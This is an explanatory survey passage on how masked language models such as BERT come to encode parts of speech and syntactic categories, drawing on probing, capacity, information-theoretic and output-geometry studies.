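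With invented scores of 90, 94, 96 and 97 for layers 0 to 3, the expected layer is (1×4 + 2×2 + 3×1)/7, or about 1.6. A second measure used a probe that learned its own weighting of the layers. By both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Traditional language software performed these tasks in much the same order, hence the paper's title. Later erasure experiments cast doubt on the ordering.

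The order held only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. In later layers, after identifying it as the thing being "smoked", they relabelled it as an organisation (the sports team). *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reported a similar order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, but the part-of-speech information was spread over several layers.

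These experiments can't show what happens to a category in the late layers. Each of Tenney and colleagues' probes could still use all the earlier layers, so a layer that lost information would add nothing. They also found 89% of part-of-speech tags correct at layer 0, so where they place parts of speech in the order of layers depends on the remaining 11% of words.

### Why accuracy can rise while capacity falls

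The researchers who measured capacity attribute the conflict to changes among the vectors of each individual word. A probe can label most words correctly by recognising them, so its early errors are largely on words such as "cut", which can be a noun or a verb. As the vectors of these words separate by part of speech, accuracy rises. Meanwhile, the vectors of every word spread out, including those of words whose part of speech was never in doubt. This makes the clouds as a whole harder to separate, but does not necessarily make the probe much less accurate.

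BERT's vectors also have a lot of spare room. In the paper's fine-tuning results, part-of-speech capacity was 0.090 after one step of further training, when the network had barely changed. This is presumably the last layer's capacity, and it was 61% of the value for the starting vectors, which was therefore about 0.148. For 33 clouds, these capacities correspond to about 220 dimensions at the start and 365 at the end. A typical random grouping needs more dimensions at the end, but a probe that can use all 768 has enough in either case.

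The result for visible words also depends on the number of training examples. The researchers trained a linear classifier for each part of speech and measured the share of its true members that it recognised. When they trained on 80% of the data and tested on 20%, this share rose with depth, as in the work of Liu and colleagues. When they trained on 10% and tested on 90%, it fell with depth, as capacity did. At masked positions the share rose with both splits, so that result is more robust.

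A small training set would favour the early layers because a word's vectors vary less in those layers. With 50 vectors per tag, a 10% split leaves five for training. In an early layer, five examples of "there" are enough, because a sixth would be nearly the same. In a late layer, a sixth may differ more, so the classifier needs more examples to learn how widely the vectors vary. With those examples, it can also benefit from the information added by context.

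The mix of words probably contributes as well. The capacity study took equal numbers of vectors from every tag, and about half of its 33 tags were closed classes, which lose the most separability. In ordinary text, tags such as singular noun appear far more often than the tag for "there", so an average over running text gives less weight to some of these closed-class tags.

### Untrained networks and random labels

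A similar dependence on probe data had already turned up in older networks. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, compared trained and untrained LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time. The trained one had learned to predict words from left to right and from right to left. A probe with one hidden layer then had to read parts of speech from the best layer of each network:

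| Share of probe data used | Each word's most frequent tag | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

When the probe was trained on all of its data, a network with random weights came within about three points of one trained on 63 million sentences. When the probe was trained on only 1% of that data, the random network did worse than the lookup table. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe had recognised neighbouring words in the untrained vectors and memorised which combinations went with which tags. To check, they trained probes to identify nearby words. These probes did better on the untrained networks than on any of the trained ones, which supports their explanation.

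Training a probe on little data favours vectors in which the tags are easy to locate, whether that structure comes from context or from the vocabulary, so it doesn't reliably show which layers encode a category. In BERT, it would favour the early layers, where the network has used hardly any context. Even starting vectors can have useful structure. With 1% of the data, the trained LSTM's starting vectors gave 89.7% accuracy, against about 79% for random ones, evidently because training had placed words with similar grammar near each other.

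Control tasks, which assign each word type a fixed random tag, address the same worry. Hewitt and Liang also applied them to an untrained network built on ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe predicted parts of speech from this network with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. But selectivity, the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on the random tags, was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. From accuracy alone, one might have concluded that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

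*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is just to memorise each word's tag. I think this objection is persuasive here.

Context improves BERT's vectors most for ambiguous words, and a control task contains no such words. Selectivity is still a useful measure of how far a probe could have relied on recognising words, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents it as the standard baseline. Some newer work adds other controls. For instance, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) randomises the probe's direction as well as the labels.

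### How few dimensions part of speech needs

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, measured how many dimensions a probe needs. They trained the probe together with a projection of BERT's vectors onto d dimensions, and looked for the smallest d that kept accuracy within five percentage points of the best. They did the same for Hewitt and Liang's random tags.

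| Layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Dimensions for part of speech | Dimensions for random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 4 | 26 |
| 1 | 84% | 5 | 128 |
| 4 | 88% | 6 | 128 |
| 8 | 88% | 7 | 256 |
| 12 | 85% | 10 | 256 |

Four dimensions could be enough to tell 45 parts of speech apart. Even two could be, because if the 45 points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. But two dimensions would not give a high capacity, because most random splits of the points into two groups alternate too often around the circle for one line to separate the groups. A probe can therefore do very well on a compact arrangement that has low capacity.

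Parts of speech took up more dimensions in later layers, even where accuracy was higher than at the start. Accuracy on the random tags fell from 77% at layer 0 to 68% at layer 12, which suggests that the word itself became harder to recognise, in line with the fall in word capacity. At layer 1, an untrained BERT needed 14 dimensions for parts of speech, compared with 5 for the trained model, and was less accurate. The few dimensions don't correspond to a few individual numbers in the vector. When Hernandez and Andreas deleted numbers one at a time, they had to keep about 512 of the 768 to preserve accuracy, though a better search might have found a smaller set.

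They then tested whether BERT uses these dimensions. They hid the subject or the verb in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", then edited the last layer's vector at the masked position by removing either four dimensions that distinguish kinds of noun or three that distinguish kinds of verb. Without the noun dimensions, BERT was worse at choosing between "author" and "authors", but its choice of verb form hardly changed. Without the verb dimensions, it was worse at choosing the verb form, but its choice of noun form hardly changed. The total probability of nouns in the subject slot fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 without the noun dimensions, and that of verbs in the verb slot fell only from 0.54 to 0.50 without the verb dimensions. BERT's predictions therefore depend on these dimensions for fine distinctions such as singular versus plural, but largely not for the broader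 choice between nouns and verbs.

### Training BERT to tag visible words

Further training can reverse the fall in part-of-speech capacity. In the capacity study, the researchers trained BERT on part-of-speech tagging, this time adjusting the whole network. Over 50 steps, capacity for visible words rose from 0.090 to 0.236, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.04 to 0.87. By the end, capacity was 1.6 times that of the starting vectors and increased across the layers. The 33 clouds now needed about 140 dimensions instead of 365.

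Capacity and F1 were strongly correlated (0.93), but across only five checkpoints, and they did not rise at the same rate. By the tenth step, F1 had reached 0.34, while capacity had risen only to 0.100. The tags were likely readable from the start, despite the initial F1 of 0.04, because Liu and colleagues' linear probe had reached 96% on the last layer of the same kind of network. Fine-tuning starts with a new, untrained output layer, so much of the early improvement probably came from learning to read categories that were already there.

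Training on tagging also made visible words easier to separate by their other labels, including semantic tags and named entities. At masked positions, it had little effect on parts of speech, and the capacity for words and named entities fell. The [MASK] token never appeared during this extra training, so the network was not rewarded for preserving its predictions of hidden words.

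## One network trained on masking, next-word prediction and translation

The controls for BERT did not settle whether filling in hidden words matters in particular. To compare training tasks, Voita and colleagues trained the same Transformer architecture separately to fill in hidden words, to predict the next word, and to translate, then tracked how the vectors of individual words changed from layer to layer. In the next-word network, information about the current word gave way to information about the next one. In the masked network, the vectors of visible words lost information about the word itself in the lower layers, then regained it at the top.

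### The matched design

Each network had six layers, half as many as the smaller BERT, and 512 numbers per vector. The three networks started from the same weights and were trained on the same English sentences, which came from translation corpora. The translation network also received the German or French versions. Voita and colleagues analysed only its encoder, the part that processes the English. They repeated the experiments with 2.5 to 38 million sentences and with different starting weights, and the findings held.

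The networks differ in more than their training task. The masked network trained for a million steps, because earlier work had found that masking needs many, while the others trained until they stopped improving. The next-word network also differs from the masked one in the context it can use, since it has access only to the words on the left. The translation encoder helps separate the effect of context from that of the training task because it uses context from both sides, as the masked network does.

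Zhang and Bowman had already compared training tasks on LSTMs. Networks trained to predict words in both directions gave the best part-of-speech tags, and with 1 million training sentences they beat translation networks trained on 5 million. Networks trained to copy their input did much worse. When the probe was trained on a tenth of its data or less, tagging from their vectors was no more accurate than giving each word its most frequent tag. Copying a sentence requires the identity of each word but not its category. Zhang and Bowman reported results for the best layer of each network, which don't show how the information changes with depth.

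### How information can leave a position and return

Voita and colleagues interpret their results through the information bottleneck, a theory of what a good internal description should keep. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied it to deep networks. If X is the input, Y the answer and T the description, the best T minimises

I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y)

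where I is mutual information and β sets how much prediction is worth relative to brevity. To predict the word after "Sarah bought herself a", it hardly matters that the buyer was Sarah rather than Anna, so a compressed description could drop the name.

In a simple layered network, each layer uses only the output of the layer below. Information about the answer can therefore only shrink:

I(X; Y) ≥ I(T₁; Y) ≥ I(T₂; Y) ≥ …

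By the inequality, later layers cannot recover information that a whole layer has lost, but a single position can regain information through attention. Suppose that in "she flew to New York", the vector at "York" comes to record little more than "end of a place name". A later layer could restore the word because "New" makes "York" likely, or because an earlier layer copied "York" into the vector at "New".

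Voita and colleagues point out that each vector is used both to predict its own output word and to supply information to other positions. After the last layer, no position draws on any other, so only the prediction matters. That is one reason to expect the top layers to specialise. But the theory is an interpretation of these networks rather than a description of their training, since the prediction loss has no term that rewards discarding information.

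### Two stages in the masked network

To estimate the mutual information, the researchers collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. At each layer they grouped nearby vectors into 10,000 clusters, then calculated how much information a vector's cluster gives about its word. If the only words were "is" and "are", and they were equally common, the cluster would give 1 bit of information when every cluster contained just one of the words, about 0.53 bits when every cluster was a 90/10 mixture, and none when every cluster was an even mixture.

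In the next-word network, information about each visible word fell with depth. It fell much less in the translation encoder, presumably because the decoder needs that information to translate the word. In the masked network, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two stages "context encoding" and "token reconstruction".

The training procedure may explain why the network blurs a word it has been given and then rebuilds it. As *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) describes it, the network learns to replace visible words that don't fit and to reproduce those that do. Half of the visible words that count towards the loss are random substitutes, so the network does better if it checks each word against its context before reproducing it.

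For an ordinary visible word, the input and the answer are the same, so a single curve mixes the loss of information about the input with the gain of information about the answer. The researchers separated the two by looking only at positions where a random word had replaced the original. In the earlier example "my dog is apple", the input is "apple" and the answer is "hairy". Information about the input word fell with depth, and information about the answer rose. The next-word network showed the same two trends, with the current word as input and the next word as answer, but the stages were less distinct.

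Newer next-word networks behave similarly. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026), Lys, Gripon and colleagues compared each layer's vectors with the network's own vocabulary vectors. Around layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, the vectors switched from resembling the current token to resembling the next one. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B made a similar switch at other depths.

### Checks that avoid mutual information

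Voita and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is hard to estimate from samples of high-dimensional vectors, so they added two other kinds of evidence. One was canonical correlation analysis, which measures how closely two sets of vectors for the same tokens match after linear transformations. By this measure, changing the training task changed the vectors far more than changing the starting weights did. The masked and translation networks were closer to each other than either was to the next-word network, perhaps because their tasks both use context from both sides and concern the current word.

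By the same measure, each layer of the translation encoder changed the vectors less than the layer below it. The other two networks lacked this steady decline, which fits a switch from encoding to prediction. The vectors of rare words changed especially strongly while the masked network was rebuilding word identity.

The researchers also blocked attention to one word at a given layer and measured how much the other words' vectors changed. Rare words had an extreme influence in every layer of the next-word network and in the first layer of the translation encoder, but not in the lower layers of the masked network. The extreme influence disappeared when the researchers retrained the next-word and translation networks with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random. At least some of the apparent effect of predicting hidden words therefore comes from training on corrupted input.

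The other check used nearest neighbours. For each of 100 words, the researchers mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of similar words, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is". They then measured how often the vectors closest to each occurrence of the word belonged to that same word, which would happen about 10% of the time by chance. The curves looked much like those for mutual information, including the masked network's recovery at the top.

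They also plotted vectors for "is", "are", "was" and "were" with 15% of the tokens masked, as in training. In the first layer, the vectors at masked positions formed their own cluster, and in later layers they separated by word. The plot is two-dimensional and covers only four words, but it agrees with the rise in capacity at masked positions in BERT.

### Whether the network really forgets the word

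Estimated information about a word can fall even when the word is still recoverable. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that in many networks without random noise, the true mutual information between a discrete input and a layer never changes, because tiny differences between vectors preserve every detail. Estimates made by sorting the activations into bins fall anyway, because they track how tightly the vectors cluster.

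In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in next-word Transformers with smooth activation functions, different texts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. The exact vector in such a network still determines the current word, even if the vector's cluster is a poor guide to it. So "forgetting" is better understood as the word having less influence on which vectors lie close together. The nearest-neighbour test also depends on closeness, so its agreement with the clustering estimate supports this geometric reading but can't show that information was lost.

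In BERT, the visible word also remains easy to recover. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a linear map from each layer's vectors back to the starting vectors, then looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same input. Even at the last layer, they identified 93% of tokens correctly. An input had only 58 tokens on average, so this is easier than picking a word from the whole vocabulary. The starting vectors also contain position, which may have helped.

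Brunner and colleagues found a gradual decline with depth and no clear recovery at the top. This doesn't refute the two stages, because a trained map can find a word that has little effect on distances, but it means the rebuilding in six-layer networks may not carry over to BERT in the same form. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) offers some support from speech. It reports that a network trained on masked audio moved away from its input and then back towards it, although the last two layers didn't follow this trend.

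### Detailed syntactic categories

The researchers then used nearest neighbours to examine syntax, with tags from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG). A CCG tag specifies what a word must combine with. *Dynamic ordering in sequence generation in Transformers* (2026) describes the tags as combinations of basic types, such as S for sentence, NP for noun phrase and N for noun, with slashes that indicate direction. X/Y means "gives an X if a Y follows", and X\Y means "gives an X if a Y precedes". In "Sarah bought a book", the words combine as follows:

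- "a" is NP/N and "book" is N, so "a book" is an NP.
- "bought" is (S\NP)/NP, so "bought a book" is S\NP, a sentence that still lacks its subject.
- "Sarah" is an NP, which completes the sentence.

In "Sarah slept", the verb takes no object, so its CCG tag is S\NP, while the Penn Treebank tags both "slept" and "bought" as past-tense verbs. Zhang and Bowman's data had 1,327 CCG tags and 45 parts of speech. Giving each word its most frequent tag was right for 71.6% of CCG tags and 89.9% of parts of speech, so CCG tags depend much more on context.

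Voita and colleagues assigned the tags with an automatic tagger and measured how often neighbouring vectors shared a tag. In the masked network, neighbours shared a tag less often in the higher layers. For the next-word network, they split each tag into a left part, which concerns earlier words such as the subject of "bought", and a right part, which concerns later words such as its object. Agreement on the left part rose first and then fell as information about the right part formed.

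The two stages suggest that a visible word's category should be clearest in the middle layers of a network trained on masking, after the network has added context and before the word's identity dominates again. This fits the middle-layer peaks that probes found in BERT. A masked position has no input word to obscure and then recover, so its category can keep getting clearer as the network forms its prediction. In a network trained on next-word prediction, the next word's category should be clearer in the later layers than the current word's.

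### Why falling CCG agreement is compatible with rising capacity

In BERT, the capacity for parts of speech rises with depth at masked positions but falls slightly at visible ones. The decline for CCG tags is consistent with this, since the CCG test evidently used visible words; Voita and colleagues don't mention masking for it.

Identifying a word also narrows down its part of speech more than its CCG tag. For example, "ate" is almost always a verb, but its CCG tag depends on whether it has an object. A top layer that groups all occurrences of "ate" together can therefore keep parts of speech separate while mixing CCG tags.

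The two measures could disagree even with the same words and labels. Suppose one number in each vector is 0 for verbs with an object and 1 for verbs without, while the other 511 numbers vary widely with the word. A vector's nearest neighbours would mostly be other occurrences of the same word, whatever their tags, but a flat boundary at 0.5 would still separate the two kinds of verb perfectly. Neither study measured the capacity of CCG tags at masked positions, which would be needed to find out whether they follow the same course there as parts of speech.

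### Consequences for choosing a training task

Voita and colleagues suggested that their results explain why masking had prepared networks for other tasks better than next-word prediction had. A next-word network loses much of the information about the current word and can't use the words to its right, so it represents neither especially well.

Later evidence supports this only in part. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained networks of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on the same data. Masking was better for classifying whole texts and answering questions. For labelling named entities, next-word training did about as well, and at 610 million parameters it did clearly better. But the researchers fine-tuned the whole network for each task and let it read in both directions, so good results don't show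 that the category was easy to read from the network before fine-tuning.

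## Why predicting a hidden word may require its category

Training rewards a masked language model only for predicting words, so it would need categories only for that task. A simple probability argument suggests that working out a hidden word's category is a natural part of predicting the word. But the way the output layer works suggests that the network's vectors would reflect categories even if no step of the computation relied on them.

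### Splitting the uncertainty

Suppose the context leaves eight words equally likely, four nouns and four verbs. That is log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. Learning that the word is a noun removes 1 bit, and picking one of the four nouns removes the other 2. If every word has exactly one category, then in general

H(word | context) = H(category | context) + H(word | category, context)

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits.

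The training loss splits in the same way. Suppose the hidden word in "my dog is [MASK]" is "hairy", and a network gives all adjectives together a probability of 0.5, with 4% of that share going to "hairy". The probability of "hairy" is then 0.02, and the loss is 3.91, of which 0.69 comes from the category and 3.22 from the word within it. If the network raised the total probability of adjectives to 1 while keeping their relative probabilities the same, the loss would fall by 0.69. Moving probability from "of" to adjectives in general lowers the loss because "hairy" gets a share, whereas moving it to "brown" alone does not.

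Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, used this split to improve models that predict words from counts of short word sequences:

P(Tuesday | party on) = P(weekday | party on) × P(Tuesday | party on, weekday)

The two sides are equal, so the split doesn't help a model that already has the right probabilities, but it does help when data is scarce. A training text may never contain "party on Tuesday", but if it contains "party on Wednesday" and "party on Friday", the model can learn that a weekday is likely after "party on". The best of Goodman's category-based models saved about 0.2 bits per word with little training data and only about 0.1 bits with the largest amount.

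The equality also holds for any other grouping, such as words with an even or odd number of letters, so it isn't enough to show that a network needs parts of speech. Linguistic categories are useful because context often determines a word's category even when many words are still possible, and because much of what a network learns about one noun applies to others. But they may not be the best choice. According to earlier work that Goodman cites, groups found automatically predict words better than part-of-speech tags do, given enough data. A network that did predict words using categories might therefore use ones that only partly match those of linguists.

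Many words have more than one category, and then the split needs a correction:

H(word | context) = H(category | context) + H(word | category, context) − H(category | word, context)

The last term is the uncertainty about the category that remains once the word is known. Suppose the four nouns and the four verbs both include "cut". Of the seven distinct words, "cut" now has a probability of 1/4 and the others 1/8 each. Choosing the category still takes 1 bit, and choosing a word within it takes 2. But a quarter of the time the word is "cut", which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the category, so the uncertainty about the word is 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 bits. A network is scored only on the word, so its score doesn't depend on resolving the remaining 0.25 bits.

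### Predicting through the category

A stronger version of the argument treats the category as the only route from context to word:

P(w | context) = Σ P(c | context) · P(w | c), summed over the categories c

Suppose the context makes a verb 90% likely and a noun 10% likely, and that "cut" makes up 2% of verbs and 1% of nouns. Then

P("cut") = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.019

If the hidden word turns out to be "cut", the probability that it is a verb is 0.018/0.019, or 94.7%. The word adds a little to the evidence from the context.

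The formula assumes that once the category is known, the context gives no further information about the word. This is exactly true of text generated by certain formal grammars, which is why theorists can prove results about masked prediction for such text, but it isn't true of English. If it were, the ratio between the probabilities of "Friday" and "Thursday" would be the same in every context that calls for a weekday, including "Thank God it's [MASK]".

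The Thursday example comes from *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992), which describes such a model built at IBM. A program sorted 260,741 words into 1,000 classes, using only counts of which words stood next to each other in 366 million words of text. It put all seven days of the week in one class, common male first names in another, and "that" with its misspellings "tha" and "theat" in a third. The model predicted the class of the next word from the classes of the previous two, then chose between words in that class by their overall frequency alone.

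On new text, this model had a perplexity of 271, meaning it was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 271 equally likely words. An ordinary word-based model reached 244, and a combination of the two reached 236. Classes therefore captured most of the useful information with only a third of the storage, but discarding the words made predictions somewhat less accurate.

Saul and Pereira (1997), in *Aggregate and mixed-order Markov models for statistical language processing*, let categories overlap, as in the "cut" example. Their context was just the previous word. With a single class, which amounts to ignoring the context, perplexity was 965, and with 32 classes it fell to 283. A full table of word pairs reached 124 on the training text. Measured in bits on that text, 32 classes captured about 60% of what the previous word could contribute. (The true share is probably higher,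 since a full table of pairs fits its own training text too well and gives some pairs in new text no probability at all.)

How much the surrounding words help, beyond revealing the hidden word's category, also depends on that category. In "can you sing happy [MASK]?", knowing that a noun is missing helps far less than the words "sing happy" do. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025), which gives this example, compared networks trained on normal text with networks trained on text whose words had been shuffled or replaced. Replacing words harmed noun prediction more, and shuffling harmed verb prediction more.

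The capacity results for BERT also conflict with the strict version of the formula. If context helped predict a word only by indicating its part of speech, two determiners would occur in the same kinds of context, and no network could separate their clouds at masked positions. Many of the 80 words in the capacity study share a part of speech, yet the capacity for words rose with depth, so BERT evidently extracts a good deal of information from context beyond the part of speech.

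### Category structure from the output layer alone

There is another way to get categories, which needs no intermediate step at all. To turn the final vector h at a masked position into predictions, the network compares it with an output vector u for every word in the vocabulary:

score(w) = u_w · h + b_w

where b_w is a fixed offset for the word. (In BERT, h has already passed through a small extra transformation.) Now suppose that the output vectors of all words in a class c have a common component g_c, so that u_w = g_c + r_w, where r_w is specific to the word. Then

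score(w) = g_c · h + r_w · h + b_w

The first term is the same for every word in the class, so it works like a score for the category, although nobody built such a score into the network.

Take four words with output vectors of three numbers and no offsets:

| Word | Shared part | Specific part | Output vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| cat | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (2, 0, −1) |
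| run | (−2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| eat | (−2, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |

For a vector h = (x, y, z), both nouns score above both verbs only if 4x is greater than |y| + |z|, so x has to be positive. Both verbs score above both nouns only if x is negative. So whenever the network scores the words correctly, the boundary x = 0 perfectly separates noun contexts from verb contexts.

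This alignment is forced only when the context leaves several words of the class open. If "dog" is the only right answer, h = (0, 0, 2) ranks it first with a probability of 0.78 without using the shared component. But a vector of the same length that leans towards the nouns, (1, 0, 1.73), raises the probability to 0.96, so training still favours the alignment. In practice, several words often fit. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that when the hidden word is a noun, masked models also give high probabilities to its synonyms and to other members of the same general kind.

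Some older networks had explicit category vectors. In Botha and Blunsom's *Compositional Morphology for Word Representations and Language Modelling* (2014), the network used one prediction vector to score each class and each word, then converted the two sets of scores into probabilities separately. BERT has only the word scores, so the argument depends on whether the output vectors for words in the same class share components.

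There are good reasons to expect that they do. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, start from a table of which words can follow which contexts. A tiny version might look like this:

| | wants to … | has to … | was very … | was so … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| eat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| happy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| tall | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

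Subtracting each column's average turns every 1 into 0.5 and every 0 into −0.5. A single direction now describes the whole table, with the verbs and their contexts at one end and the adjectives and their contexts at the other. A larger table needs more directions, which the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, finds in order of importance. Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that training on next-word prediction leads the vectors for words and contexts towards this factorisation, although the network never builds the table. In a table of 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from simple children's stories, combinations of the leading directions picked out past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. Contexts such as "want to" and "have to" lined up with infinitives. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) likewise reports that the word vectors of trained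 networks tend to cluster by grammatical category.

The theory makes assumptions that BERT doesn't meet. It assumes that training can choose the vector for each context freely and that each vector has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, and its vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. The theory also requires the same context to occur with several different words. A long passage with one gap usually occurs only once, with one answer, so two nouns would share no column in the table unless the network treated similar passages alike. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) examines when such geometry can emerge without shared continuations.

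In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) studied nouns in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy in which, for example, a bird is an animal and an animal is an organism. Words closer together in the hierarchy appear near each other in text more often, and Nava and Wyart's measure of this dropped by about 70% with each step of distance. From this pattern alone, they derived that the main direction of contrast among organisms should separate plants from animals, and the next ones should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The output vectors of Gemma 2B, a next-word model, matched the predicted directions much better than shuffled vectors did.

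Other researchers had explained some of this geometry by its usefulness for controlling concepts separately. Nava and Wyart reproduced it without any such purpose and concluded that the organisation may be useful for function "but is not driven by it". Their test covers only unambiguous nouns and output vectors, and it doesn't explain how a network works out from context that a noun is missing.

### What random masking teaches about context

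Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, examine what the network has to learn about the relations between words. An earlier idea was that filling some gaps prepares the model for a later task. Filling in "I [MASK] this movie" with "like" or "hate", for instance, is practice in judging sentiment. But random masking mostly produces gaps such as "I like [MASK] movie", from which the model learns nothing about sentiment.

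Researchers gave BERT further training on texts from three classification tasks, hiding only task-related words, only other words, or random words. Hiding task-related words gave the best results after fine-tuning. Random masking did about as well as hiding only the other words, and both beat no further training, so most of the benefit of random masking must come from something more general than predicting task-related words.

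Their explanation is that masked prediction teaches direct dependencies between words. "Goal" and "referee" often occur in the same text because both belong to football, but neither calls for the other in a particular sentence. A simple count of co-occurrences can't distinguish this from the link between a verb and its object. Masked prediction can, because the other words are visible and usually give away the topic. The relevant quantity is the conditional mutual information

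I(x_i ; x_j | all other words)

which measures how much word j reveals about word i when the rest of the sentence is already known. If Z stands for the topic, ignoring it changes this quantity by at most 2·H(Z | all other words), which is close to zero when the other words make the topic obvious. They also proved that the lower a network's prediction loss, the closer the dependencies implied by its probabilities come to the true ones.

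To extract the dependencies from BERT, they masked two words at a time, had the network refill them alternately for 2,000 steps, and calculated how strongly each depended on the other. They then connected the words of each sentence into a tree along the strongest links. The table shows the percentage of links in the correct grammatical tree that each method found:

| Method | Sentences of up to 10 words | Sentences of 24 words on average |
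|---|---|---|
| Random tree | 28.50 | 9.14 |
| Simple co-occurrence | 33.94 | 28.05 |
| BERT, actual words only | 52.44 | 44.75 |
| Linking each word to the next | 54.13 | 47.69 |
| Klein and Manning's parser (2004) | 55.91 | 48.76 |
| BERT, averaged over possible words | 58.74 | 50.62 |

BERT did only slightly better than a method that links neighbouring words, but it found different links. It recovered 59% of the links between verbs and direct objects, against 30% for the neighbour method, but was much worse at linking the parts of compound numbers. Klein and Manning's parser learned from correct part-of-speech tags, which BERT did not have.

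These dependencies are not themselves categories. In one sentence, the method linked "or" to "either" instead of to the noun that the grammar prescribes, and a network can learn that pairing without representing conjunctions as a category. But Zhang and Hashimoto got a better tree when they averaged over the words that could have filled the gaps instead of using only the actual words. Grammatical links may therefore depend more on the range of words that fit than on individual pairs, and a category describes such a range compactly.

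### Three accounts of the categories in BERT

In *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, the researchers guessed that BERT uses category information to predict the hidden word. The arguments above suggest two alternatives to this guess, so there are three accounts to compare:

- **Intermediate step.** The network works out the category from context, and later layers use it to narrow down the word.
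- **By-product.** The network gathers evidence for individual words. Categories become separable because similar words have similar output vectors.
- **Information for other positions.** The category at one gap helps the network interpret the words around it, including other gaps. In a sentence of 20 tokens, training hides two or three on average, so this situation is common.

More than one of them could be true, and the balance could differ between categories. But they lead to different expectations:

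| | Depth at which the category becomes readable | Effect of removing it in a middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate step | Before the word, and more clearly than the current word guesses imply | Later layers predict the hidden word worse |
| By-product | Together with the word guesses, and no more clearly than they imply | Little harm beyond the loss of word evidence |
| Other positions | Before the last layers, possibly fading at the end | Predictions at other positions get worse |

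The parallel rise in capacity for words and categories fits the intermediate-step and by-product accounts equally well, since both imply that words and categories should be easier to separate near the output. Neither account implies by what factor each capacity should grow, so the similar size of the two increases doesn't favour either one. The parallel rise fits the third account less naturally, because no other position can draw on the vector after the last layer, so any growth in that layer needs a different explanation.

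A category could become readable several layers before the word even if the network doesn't use the category to predict the word, because a category is easier to identify from partial evidence. Suppose that halfway through the network, the evidence gives four nouns a probability of 0.2 each and four verbs 0.05 each. The best guess at the word would be right 20% of the time, while the best guess at the category would be right 80% of the time.

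A fairer comparison would train a word readout for each layer, add up its probabilities within each category, and check whether a probe for the category does better than these sums. If it does, the layer has information about the category that isn't just a summary of its word guesses. (The readout has to be trained separately because BERT's own output layer may not suit the vectors of earlier layers.)

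Interventions can reveal more, but the choice of layer matters. In the last layer, the shared component of the output vectors affects the scores under all three accounts, so removing it should change the predictions whichever account is correct. An edit in a middle layer can also affect the output directly, because each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. To test whether later layers respond to the category, one could make the edit while keeping what those layers add at its original value. If the prediction changes as much as it does when those layers run normally after the edit, they weren't using the category.

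Evidence that the hidden word is "dog" is also evidence that it is a noun, so removing the category from a model's representations removes some evidence about the word too. Any damage to the model's predictions therefore has to be compared with the damage from removing a similar amount of other information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether BERT uses part of speech to predict words, and the answer depends heavily on this comparison.

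To test the account based on other positions, a researcher must remove the category at one gap and measure the prediction at another. The choice of labels also matters, because the best grouping for predicting a word isn't always the best for using it as context. In Goodman's example, "a" and "an" follow much the same words, so they can be grouped together when the task is to predict them from what came before. But hardly any word can follow both, so predicting the next word requires separating them. The Penn Treebank tags both as determiners, so an experiment that removes only this tag would leave the distinction between them intact.

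## Masked models trained on text from a known grammar

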